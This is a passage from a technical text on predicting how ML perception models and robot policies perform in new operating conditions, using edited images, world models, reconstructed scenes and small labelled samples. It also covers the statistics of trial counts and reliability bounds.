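All the methods above need test results from conditions like those in the operating domain. If nobody tested a pedestrian detector at night, context reweighting has no night-time failure rate to use, and an embedding map may label most night-time images "unknown". Engineers can fill this gap by creating the missing conditions artificially from data they already have.

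Recreating the new conditions is simplest for a detector, because editing a daytime image to look like night leaves every pedestrian in place. The original labels still apply, so the engineer can count the misses directly. This miss rate replaces the missing *g(c)* in the reweighting formula. The engineer no longer needs night-time tests, but must assume that the detector misses pedestrians at the same rate in the edited images as it would in real darkness.

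A robot that handles objects is harder to test with edited images. Its control network, which roboticists call a policy, chooses actions repeatedly during a task, and each action changes what the cameras record next, so a single edited image doesn't show whether the robot would have dropped an object. Some researchers look for signs of failure in the edited first image, while others also generate the rest of the episode.

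### Predicting success from an edited first image

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, worked from the first image. Their system, RoboART, which they developed at Google DeepMind, predicts how often a robot arm will manage to pick up an object after one change to its surroundings. It needs access to the policy, the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions, and images from the start of ordinary episodes. The steps are as follows:

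1. An image-editing model changes each image according to a written instruction, such as adding a black bin at the edge of the table mat.
2. The editor produces four versions, and a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) picks the best one or rejects them all.
3. The policy computes an embedding of the edited image, and RoboART averages its distance to the most similar embeddings of ordinary training images.
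4. RoboART sets a threshold so that the share of ordinary images lying farther away than this matches the policy's known failure rate.
5. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of edited images beyond the threshold.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary episodes. The threshold is then set so that 35 of 100 ordinary images lie beyond it. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light lie beyond the same threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

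In ordinary conditions, RoboART's prediction is correct by construction, because step 4 fixes how many images lie beyond the threshold. Sorting the images by file size would give an equally correct prediction, since RoboART doesn't check whether the images beyond the threshold lead to failures. The held-out images came from a motion planner's demonstrations, so nobody knows whether the policy would have succeeded from the same starting positions.

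In any other condition, the equation is a hypothesis, and Majumdar and colleagues call it one. It predicts too low a success rate if a change shifts the embedding far without disturbing the grasp, and too high a rate if a change barely shifts the embedding but makes the robot miss. Average thresholded confidence relies on a similar hypothesis about confidence instead of distance.

Each prediction also applies to a single change, so an engineer still needs context reweighting to predict performance at a whole site.

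### The hardware trials

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two policies that produce movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. One is a hybrid that leaves the approach to a conventional motion planner, and the other controls the whole movement. Each had succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under ordinary conditions. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times under each of twelve changes, for more than 500 trials in all. The changes were three colours of light, three colours of table mat, four distracting objects, a person beside the table and a different table height.

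The effects were hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, although its training data included objects in many positions. A person close to the table made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more than the person.

The researchers also ran the last three steps on real first images from the trials to test the distance measure without the editing. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the predicted and true orders of the twelve changes are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

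| | Hybrid policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images: average error | 10 points | 19 points |
| Edited images: rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Real images: average error | 20 points | 21 points |
| Real images: rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Majumdar and colleagues consider an error of 19 points roughly within the noise of 20 trials. But that noise would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, which could explain most of the hybrid policy's error but not most of the second policy's. They also did not compare RoboART with a simpler prediction, such as the same success rate for all twelve changes.

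The hybrid policy's error was twice as large with real images as with edited ones, although perfect edits would give the same predictions as real images apart from random variation. The researchers point out that they had only about 20 real images per change, compared with 100 edited ones. The real-image check also used slightly different settings, but with those settings the edited images still gave an error of only 12 points. Flaws in the edits may also have partly cancelled flaws in the distance measure.

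For the second policy, the usual threshold classed most of the real images as unusual, so the researchers recalculated the threshold as if the policy's ordinary success rate were 80% instead of 65%. Without trials in the new conditions, an engineer would have had no reason to make this correction.

The results also depend on how many ordinary images RoboART uses for comparison and how many neighbours it averages. Across the settings tried, the average error ranged from 10 to 23 points for the hybrid policy and from 19 to 25 points for the other policy, whose rank correlation fell as low as 0.17. The main results use different settings for each policy, both among the best tried. Choosing such settings would again require trials in the new conditions.

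Majumdar and colleagues list several limits of RoboART. Edits that recolour the light do not move the shadows as real lamps would. RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object may have a different shape or position in each. A change that the cameras do not record, such as a heavier object that looks the same, does not affect the prediction. Because RoboART uses only the first image of an episode, it misses problems that appear later.

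The predicted order was still good enough for choosing where to collect more training data. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success and retrained the hybrid policy on them. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven.

### Generating the whole episode

A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will record after each action. It lets engineers run a policy without a robot. The policy receives generated images and outputs an action, the world model generates the next images, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

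*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes such a system, which Google DeepMind built from its video generator Veo 2. The team trained Veo 2 further on robot data to predict the images from all four cameras, given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They compared simulated and real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

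The team then tested conditions that were not in the robot's training data. They edited the overhead image and used another version of Veo to generate matching images for the other three cameras, which addresses RoboART's problem with inconsistent views. The edits introduced a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The team also rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects so they could compare the predictions with trials in the same conditions.

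For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most, and the real trials showed the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was calculated from very few conditions. The predicted rates were again too low.

The videos can also show why a policy fails. In one video, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a familiar banana instead. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team reproduced the unsafe behaviour with real props. RoboART could not have predicted this behaviour, since an unusual first image doesn't show what the robot will do. But the generated videos handle contact with small objects poorly, and in one of them a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is holding something else.

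### Rebuilding a site from a video

A conventional simulator calculates contact and motion from physical laws, so objects do not appear from nowhere, but building a realistic copy of a particular room used to take a long time. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the copy from a two- to five-minute video. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured discs, to reproduce how the room looks from any angle. It extracts solid surfaces from the same data for the physics, and creates movable objects from photographs with a 3D generator. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Someone still has to visit the site, but does not need to run the robot there.

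Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its copy. They scored partial progress as well as full success. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. In the same experiments, an open-source video world model ranked the policies badly because it often generated impossible interactions with objects.

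Before the test, Jain and colleagues trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on data that included 10% simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. In a separate experiment on one policy, combining simulated images with real motion reduced performance by about 25%, while combining real images with simulated motion did not reduce it. The extra training makes the policy less sensitive to the simulator's appearance, but it also means that the results are for a slightly different network from the one whose performance an engineer wants to predict. The method also does not cover soft objects or complex contact, and the researchers say that it cannot fully replace real trials.

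### A good ranking with the wrong success rates

Most of these studies use two figures to measure how well the simulator predicts real success rates. The first is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line. The second is the mean maximum rank violation. Each policy's maximum violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is no such policy. These values are then averaged over all policies. For example, if three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30% but simulated rates of 50%, 55% and 10%, only the first two are in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 10 points, so the mean maximum rank violation is (10 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 7 points (0.07).

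Neither figure measures how close the predicted success rates are to the real ones. A simulator that halved every rate would have a perfect correlation and no rank violations, yet it would predict 45% for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time. Good values on both figures therefore don't show that a simulator is well calibrated, although Jain and colleagues describe such a simulator that way.

*SimFoundry* (2026), another system for building simulated scenes, kept policies in the right order but underestimated their success rates. In a dish-stacking task, three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials, but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation was 0.883 and the rank violation was zero, although the predictions were off by 47 points on average. In a second task, the real success rates were 48%, 60% and 32%, while the simulated rates were 4%, 20% and 0%,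 with a correlation of 0.915. If a customer required 90% success, the stacking simulations would lead an engineer to reject two policies that succeeded in every real trial of that task.

Many researchers only want the ranking, because they are choosing between versions of a policy. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *WorldEval* that they do not aim to reproduce a policy's real behaviour exactly. Their video world model takes the policy's internal representation of an action as input, instead of the action itself. Across three tasks, its results had an average correlation of 0.942 with real success rates, compared with 0.411 for a hand-built simulator. They compared only four policies, and with four data points, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation above 0.9 one time in twenty. A single high value is therefore weak evidence, but high values in all three tasks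 are much harder to attribute to chance.

A safety engineer instead has to check one fixed network against the rate required by the specification, and may have no second policy to compare it with. The engineer might be able to correct the simulator's rates by fitting a line between simulated and real rates in conditions where real results exist. This works only if the simulator's error stays the same in the new conditions.

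### Familiar actions underrated, unfamiliar ones overrated

The error varied in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, where Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) introduced the system later named WorldGym. They trained a video world model on data that included episodes by one particular policy, then evaluated that policy in it. They also evaluated versions of the policy with random noise added to its actions, which produced movements absent from the world model's training data. The reference, standing in for the real world, was the conventional simulator LIBERO.

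The last column of the table gives the world model's results after a correction, which comes from fitting a straight line to the four results for the original policy.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Predicted by world model | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% | 87% |
| Original, object tasks | 72% | 56% | 77% |
| Original, goal tasks | 56% | 28% | 55% |
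| Original, long tasks | 47% | 16% | 46% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% | 73% |
| Moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% | 55% |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% | 43% |

The correction works well for the familiar policy but makes the predictions for the noisy ones much worse. With slight noise, the error rises from 41 points to 64. An engineer who had checked the simulator only on familiar behaviour would expect its predictions to be too low and would raise them even where they were already far too high.

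Quevedo and colleagues emphasize that the world model kept the policies in the right order, which is true within each group but not between groups. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the original policy succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The slightly noisy policy succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the world model, where it ranked higher. The 8-point difference in the world model is within the random variation, but the true difference was more than 55 points in the other direction.

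The likely cause is that the world model tends to generate a false success when given actions unlike those in its training data. Operating conditions that disrupt a policy will often lead it to produce such actions. The later WorldGym tests compare the world model's results with a real robot's success rates on 17 tasks, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026).

### Results from 2026

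Newer studies report the same tendency to show false successes. *MiraBench* (2026) gave three video models instructions altered so that the robot should fail. One model showed the robot succeeding anyway in 60% of the videos, the second in 38% and the third in none. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality, even though one correlated better with real results than the other.

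Making a model more pessimistic does not solve the problem. In an experiment in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), researchers labelled every disturbed training episode as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model was less optimistic, but it also gave low scores to actions that work, so it was worse at telling success from failure than a model trained on correct labels.

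Some systems now predict the rates themselves more accurately. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports an average error of 7.1 points over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, down from 12.9 for the model it improves on. The older model often showed a task as completed after a failed grasp. Averaged over all 24, the new model's predictions were 0.4 points too high, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. These predictions were again compared with results from a conventional simulator, so the 7.1-point error doesn't include any difference between that simulator and a real robot.

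Reconstructed scenes vary more in how accurately they predict real performance. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated success rates were close to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The simulated rates in *DREAM* (2026) were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks, but only 0.74 after including three tasks that require precision. In one of these, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation.

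Researchers have also begun to identify what makes video models reliable. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven models using 324,000 generated video segments and found that continuing to follow the robot's actions throughout a long video matters more than making each frame look realistic. Their main measure is still the correlation with real outcomes. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a world model to also track the state of the task raised its average correlation with real success rates from 0.602 to 0.885.

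*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation between predicted and real success rates among the new results, 0.983, for six policies with 90 real sessions each. The paper's world model receives the first image of a session and the policy's whole sequence of actions, and predicts what those actions lead to. This is easier than predicting performance in a new domain, where the policy must choose its actions based on generated images and an early mistake in the images can change all the later actions and images.

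Safety depends on the kind of failure as well as the rate, since hitting a person is worse than dropping a cup on the table. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce how often each type of failure occurs, and found average errors ranging from 16 to 34 points. The model whose success rates best matched the reference had a correlation of 0.60 for success, but only 0.35 for failures in carrying out a movement.

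*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that simulation agreed with the real ranking of policies in eight of nine comparisons. It also tried to predict how reliable a simulated scene would be from measures of its visual quality, but fitting that prediction requires real results from other scenes. Two surveys warn against relying on earlier checks when the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends repeating the comparison with real outcomes after a policy update. Even if the network is fixed, a new domain can lead it into new situations.

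*RoboWorld* (2026) applies these techniques to places where large-scale trials are impractical. It edits ordinary robot images to show eight settings, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and the inside of a spacecraft, then runs policies in a video world model starting from the edited images. The results had a correlation of 0.970 with the policies' scores on an ordinary real-world leaderboard. This could mean that the ranking stays the same in a mine or that the edits hardly affect the simulation, and only trials in a real mine could distinguish the two.

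## The case for trials and labels in the new domain

Running robot trials in a real mine would directly measure how often a policy fails there, and labelling a few hundred images from a new city would do the same for a pedestrian detector. On the bollard street, every label-free method had to produce the same estimate for both worlds, although the detector's performance differed by 24 points between them. Labelling 50 of the dim crops would have been enough to tell the worlds apart, since about 35 would show people in world A and about 15 in world B.

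An engineer who measures the failure rate on a sample from the operating domain does not need the stability assumption. The sample still has to represent the conditions of use, and a week of footage from June does not represent December. But a safety assessor can check how the engineer collected the sample, whereas nobody can check the stability assumption without labels. The sample also gives an estimate of the failure rate with a stated confidence, which a safety claim needs and label-free predictions rarely provide.

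### What a hundred labels are worth

If an engineer draws *n* independent cases at random and the true rate is *p*, the measured rate falls within

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

of the true one about 95% of the time. For a detector with a recall of 70%, 100 labelled pedestrians give a margin of 9 points. That is close to the 10-point errors of the context predictions on JAAD and Cityscapes, but the comparison understates the value of the labels. Only one sample in twenty misses by more than the margin. The average error of a 100-pedestrian sample is 3.7 points, and even 13 pedestrians would give an average error of about 10. Quadrupling the sample also halves the margin, while a larger Berkeley test set would not have removed the bias.

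The formula assumes independent cases. Pedestrians in the same image share its lighting and background, so a detector tends to find or miss them together. If the 100 pedestrians come from 20 images with five in each, and outcomes within an image have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows from 9 to 13 points. *Physical AI* similarly warns about robot trials that share a setup or an operator. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, uses the number of objects as the sample size, so a hundred attempts on five objects count as a sample of five.

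Robot trials cost much more than labels, so samples are usually small. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 trials. At a success rate of 65%, 20 trials give a margin of error of 21 points and an average error of 8.5 points, hardly better than RoboART's 10 points for one of its policies.

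*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin of error for 10 trials at about 30 points near a 50% success rate and 19 points near 90%. The 19-point figure is too simple, because it would put the upper limit above 100%. An exact calculation for 9 successes in 10 trials gives a range from about 55% to almost 100%. Both *RoboLab* and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimate that a 10-point margin requires about 100 trials. Testing one policy to that margin under each of twelve different changes would take about 1,200 trials.

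The number of trials needed also depends on whether an engineer is comparing two policies or checking one against a requirement. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each. An engineer checking one fixed network against a required rate of 60% needs only about 180 trials for the same confidence if the network's true rate is 70%, because the required rate has no sampling error.

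Guarantees for each class need enough labels in each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* gives a procedure for building sets of possible labels that contain the true label at a stated rate. With two classes and 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 42 labelled examples per class before it can rule out any label at a rate of 90%, and 437 at a rate of 99%. If only one image crop in 50 shows a pedestrian, an engineer has to label about 2,100 crops to find 42 pedestrians.

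*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* gets more from a small labelled sample by splitting it. One part trains a second model to predict where the old network fails, and the other part calibrates the prediction sets. The guarantee on average coverage holds however the domain has changed, as long as the labelled sample and the future inputs come from the same population.

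### Rare harms and the rule of three

If a robot harms someone with probability *p* in each trial, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. This result, called the rule of three, lets an engineer claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

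| Independent trials | Margin at a true rate of 70% | Upper limit if no trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 14% |
| 100 | 9 points | 3% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 1.6 points | 0.1% |

A perfect record in 20 trials is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of one in seven. *Physical AI* gives a slightly more cautious limit for the same record, a success rate of at least 83.2%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the lower end.

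Under the rule, showing that a harm is rare takes a very large number of trials. In the 2019 robot study, the simulated robot with its safety function collided in 0.007% of runs. Showing that a real robot's rate is below that would take about 43,000 trials without a collision, which is a month of testing at one trial a minute, day and night. A robot that meets the requirement may also fail the test. If the requirement is 1 collision in 1,000 runs and the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the robot has only a 22% chance of completing the required 3,000 trials without a collision.

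### Stopping early and choosing the next trial

An engineer can run fewer trials by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test after every trial would make false conclusions more likely, so sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares two policies with up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, which give partial credit for reaching or grasping an object. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a sequential test on graded scores cuts hardware trials by about 45%, and a continuous score can establish in 18 trials a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials. Graded scores are less useful for safety claims, because an average progress score does not give the probability of a collision.

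The choice of test conditions also matters. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, use the results so far to choose the next trial. They tested one policy on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. They excluded positions that the arm could not reach or where objects would overlap, which left 2,331 combinations of task and conditions. They ran all of them on the real robot, at about a minute each, to have a complete record for comparison.

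Their method works as follows:

1. Run 30 trials in randomly chosen conditions and score each one for progress.
2. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the score and its uncertainty from the position, height and camera.
3. Use a selection rule to choose the untested condition where a trial would be most informative.
4. Run that trial, refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

The best combination used a deep ensemble as the surrogate, which is a group of small networks trained on the same results from different random starting points. Its selection rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, looks for conditions where the networks contradict one another:

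information gained = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of each network

Suppose scores run from 0 to 2. At one position the robot is erratic, so every network predicts that the score could be anything in that range. At another, half the networks confidently predict 0 and the other half confidently predict 2. The combined uncertainty is high at both positions, but only a trial at the second would show which networks are right.

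Liao and colleagues replayed this process on their complete record with a budget of 100 trials per task. Active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials. On a measure that also rewards a realistic estimate of uncertainty, it saved 50 to 65 trials. These savings are in trials, not hours. A real run could require a new table height or camera position after almost every trial, which might take longer than working through all the positions at one height.

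The resulting map of scores is well suited to context reweighting. The engineer can weight the surrogate's prediction for each condition by how common that condition will be, using results from the operating domain itself. A plain average of the selected trials would be misleading, because the selection rule favours uncertain conditions. However, the surrogate relies on its own assumption that similar conditions give similar scores. Its error levelled off above zero with every method tried, and it does not give the guaranteed margin of a random sample.

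Liao and colleagues also found that the effects of several changes roughly added up. Changing the camera position and table height together lowered the score by about the sum of the two separate drops. If this holds elsewhere, engineers could predict the effects of many combinations by testing each change alone. The policy was least sensitive to table height in these tests, whereas in the RoboART trials changing the height by a few centimetres had cut the success rate to about 10%. The new height in Liao and colleagues' tests may have been easy because it lay midway between two heights from the training data.

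### Correcting predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with predictions for many unlabelled cases. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, credit the idea to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). For accuracy, their version of the estimate is

accuracy on the labelled sample + ω × (average prediction for all cases − average prediction for the labelled cases)

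Suppose an engineer has 10,000 images from the operating domain and labels 100 of them at random. The network gets 74 of them right. Its average confidence is 83% on those 100 images but 80% on all 10,000, so the labelled images were probably a little easier than the rest. With ω = 1, subtracting this 3-point difference lowers the accuracy estimate from 74% to 71%. The network is overconfident by 9 points on the labelled images, but a constant error in the confidence scores doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels when one average confidence is subtracted from the other.

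The weight ω, which the engineer estimates from the data, controls how much to rely on the predictions. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate in large samples is

variance from labels alone × ( 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) )

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, *n* is the number of labelled cases and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. If ρ is 0.5, 100 labels are worth about 133, and the margin at 70% accuracy falls from 9 to 7.8 points. If the predictions are useless, the best weight is zero and the result is the same as from the labels alone.

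Zou and colleagues extend the method to recall and the false positive rate. They also show that it can fail to help when a network's answers replace the missing labels. For example, if the engineer treats every answer as correct, the predicted accuracy is 100% both for all cases and for the labelled ones, so the correction is zero. Using confidence scores instead avoids this problem.

In one example, a model used density to tell red wine from white, and only 20% to 30% of the wines had labels. A second model predicted the colour from all the chemical measurements. Using those predictions cut the standard error of the true positive rate, or recall, from 2.6 to 1.2 percentage points, about the same as if every wine had been labelled. Halving a standard error normally takes four times as many labels. But the second model could identify the colour almost perfectly, and no model can identify shapes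 on a dark street that accurately.

The method can also handle covariate shift. To estimate performance on the unlabelled cases, Zou and colleagues weight each labelled case by the odds that a case of its kind is unlabelled. In the earlier day and night example, if there are as many unlabelled images as labelled ones, these odds equal the importance weights of 0.375 and 3.5. The proof also assumes covariate shift. If all the labels come from the old domain, they cannot confirm this assumption, and prediction-powered inference reduces only the random error.

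An engineer who labels images from the operating domain can make the assumption true by design. For example, the engineer might label half of the night-time images and one in 20 of the daytime ones, choosing at random within each group. To estimate performance across the whole domain, the engineer counts each labelled night-time image as 2 and each daytime one as 20. This works only if every kind of image has some chance of being selected.

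For robots, Badithela and colleagues use simulation results as the predictions. They ran a policy on real objects and on 3D copies of the same objects, then used the differences to correct a larger set of simulations. A simulator that always scores 20 points too low would therefore not bias the estimate. With 60 real objects, 700 additional simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated results, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 points, equivalent to saving over 25% of the hardware trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

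Unlike the formula above, their intervals are valid for small samples. But the proof assumes that the real and the additional simulated objects come from the same population. In the experiments, the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, and the additional ones came from a public collection that the researchers filtered for similar categories and shapes.

### Reliability assessment in software engineering

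Software engineers have long tested programs according to an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. Testers draw inputs from the profile, count the failures and calculate a confidence bound as above. For a classifier, testers estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that the network gets the next random input wrong.

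*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adds evidence about robustness, which is whether the network's answer stays correct when an input changes slightly. As described earlier, the method weights the error rate in each small cell of the input space by the share of operational inputs that fall in that cell. Zhao and colleagues measure the error rate by running the network on many inputs generated within the cell. A single labelled image can provide many test cases because its label applies throughout its cell.

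Most cells in a large input space contain no labelled example. In each of these cells, Zhao and colleagues run the network on random points and take its most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts the cell as free of errors. They acknowledge that treating the most common answer as correct is a strong assumption when a network performs very poorly in some regions.

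On a two-dimensional example, the method estimated a misclassification rate of 0.49%, although the error on the test set was 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile, in which case the test error directly estimates the same rate. They attribute the lower figure to the network's robustness, but undetected errors in empty cells could also contribute.

The upper confidence bound, 0.4899%, is barely higher than the estimate, 0.4891%. It matches the published formula only if the figure reported as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method gave a misclassification rate of 23.4%, higher than the test error of 8.5%, because the network often failed on slightly altered images. This result doesn't show whether real cameras would produce such alterations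 as often as the method assumes.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, connect this rate to the safety of a whole system. In their example, an underwater vehicle inspects pipelines and cables. A misclassified object can lead to a wrong path, then to an unsafe distance from the equipment and then to a collision. They arrange such chains in a fault tree and work back from the tolerable risk of the final event to the reliability the classifier needs. They suggest human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for tolerable risk, but note that data on human performance may be lacking.

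### Where trials are impossible or too late

Dong and colleagues tested the underwater vehicle only in simulation. Real missions take place close to oil rigs and wind turbines, where a failed trial could cause the accident the test is meant to rule out. Nobody can ethically measure a car's collision rate by sending children into the road at night. Some operating domains do not exist yet, such as a factory still under construction. In these cases, a label-free prediction is often the only estimate available.

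Predictions can also help engineers decide where to test. The earlier detector had predicted failure rates of 10% by day and 40% at night, in a domain where 70% of driving is at night. For these rates, the best split of 100 labels is 79 night-time and 21 daytime images, which gives a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for a simple random sample. The improvement is small. If the predictions are wrong, the split is less efficient, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the engineer weights the two groups by their true frequencies.

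For rare harms, a prediction could save many more trials, but only if it is right. Suppose an engineer predicts that collisions happen only in one context, which makes up 1% of operation. After 3,000 trials in that context without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the collision rate there, and so of 1 in 100,000 on the context's contribution to the overall rate. With trials sampled at random from all operation, the engineer would need 300,000 without a collision to support the same limit on the overall rate. But the 3,000 trials give no evidence about the other 99% of operation. To show by trials alone that collisions there also contribute at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate, the engineer would need almost 300,000 more trials without a collision.

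## Whether performance within a context carries over

Engineers who cannot run trials must decide whether to trust a prediction made from old test results. Context reweighting is accurate only if, for example, dark city streets in the new domain are as hard for the network, on average, as those in the test set. Advocates of trials doubt that they are. Predictions from embedding maps and edited images rely on a similar assumption.

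### How far a changed failure rate moves the prediction

Suppose that no context's failure rate differs between the two domains by more than *d*. The resulting error in the prediction is then at most *d* as well:

|Σ p_O(c) [g_T(c) − g_O(c)]| ≤ Σ p_O(c) |g_T(c) − g_O(c)| ≤ d

The shares *p_O(c)* add up to one, so the middle expression is an average of numbers that are all *d* or less. For the detector with a predicted failure rate of 31%, a *d* of 5 percentage points means the true rate is between 26% and 36%. Sampling noise and errors in the assumed mix of contexts would widen that range.

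An engineer can also work backwards from the requirement to find how much the failure rates can rise. If the specification allows an overall failure rate of 35%, the detector still passes as long as no context's rate rises by more than 4 points. If only the night-time rate rises, it can rise by up to 5.7 points, because night makes up 70% of the driving.

Unlabelled images from the new domain can show how common each context is, but not how often the network fails in each one. On the bollard street, for example, *d* was 40 points, but the images were the same as in the world where it was zero. An engineer without labels from the new domain therefore has to assume a value for *d*.

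### A hidden feature whose mix changes

A hidden feature can change a context's failure rate, as rain did on the wet nights. Distance could too. Suppose that on dark city streets a detector misses 20% of the pedestrians within 30 metres and 60% of those farther away, and that nobody recorded distance. A quarter of the pedestrians in the test set are far away, so the measured miss rate for the context is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. The new city has wide avenues, where 60% of the pedestrians are far away, so the rate there is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%.

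For a hidden feature with two values, the change in the context's failure rate is

change in the feature's share × difference between its two failure rates

which here is 0.35 × 40 = 14 points. A hidden feature therefore does little harm if it barely affects failure or if its mix stays about the same. Distance is a plausible culprit on both counts, since cities differ in the width of their streets and the size of a pedestrian's box had the largest effect on recall in Ponn and colleagues' study.

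With separate contexts for near and far pedestrians, an engineer who knows that 60% of the new pedestrians are far away can use the same test results to predict a rate of 44%. If that share is unknown, the rate still lies between 20% and 60%, provided that nothing else has changed.

### A new camera on the same street

A new camera can change the failure rate even if the street, lighting and pedestrians stay the same, because the network receives different images and may make more mistakes on them. The camera may also change features computed from the images, such as brightness, and so put a scene in the wrong context.

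The second problem can make a prediction badly wrong on its own. Suppose the new camera brightens its images, so that half of the night scenes are recorded as day, while the detector fails as often as before in real daylight (10%) and real darkness (40%). If 70% of the driving is at night, only 35% is recorded as night. The predicted failure rate is then 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 40% = 20.5%, but the true rate is 31%. Taking the time of day from a clock would help, whereas computing more features from the same images might not.

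Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, isolated the effect of camera settings on accuracy. They photographed 1,000 pictures of everyday objects and animals under six kinds of lighting, using automatic exposure and 27 manual combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The pictures, lighting and correct labels were the same for every setting. Averaged over twelve networks, accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 58.3% with the best single manual setting. A table of failure rates by object and lighting, measured with one of these two settings, would be off by 24 points on average for the other.

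The camera settings were extreme, with shutter times from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, so replacing one dashcam with another should usually matter less. Still, the experiment shows that the stability assumption can fail even when the description of the scene is complete.

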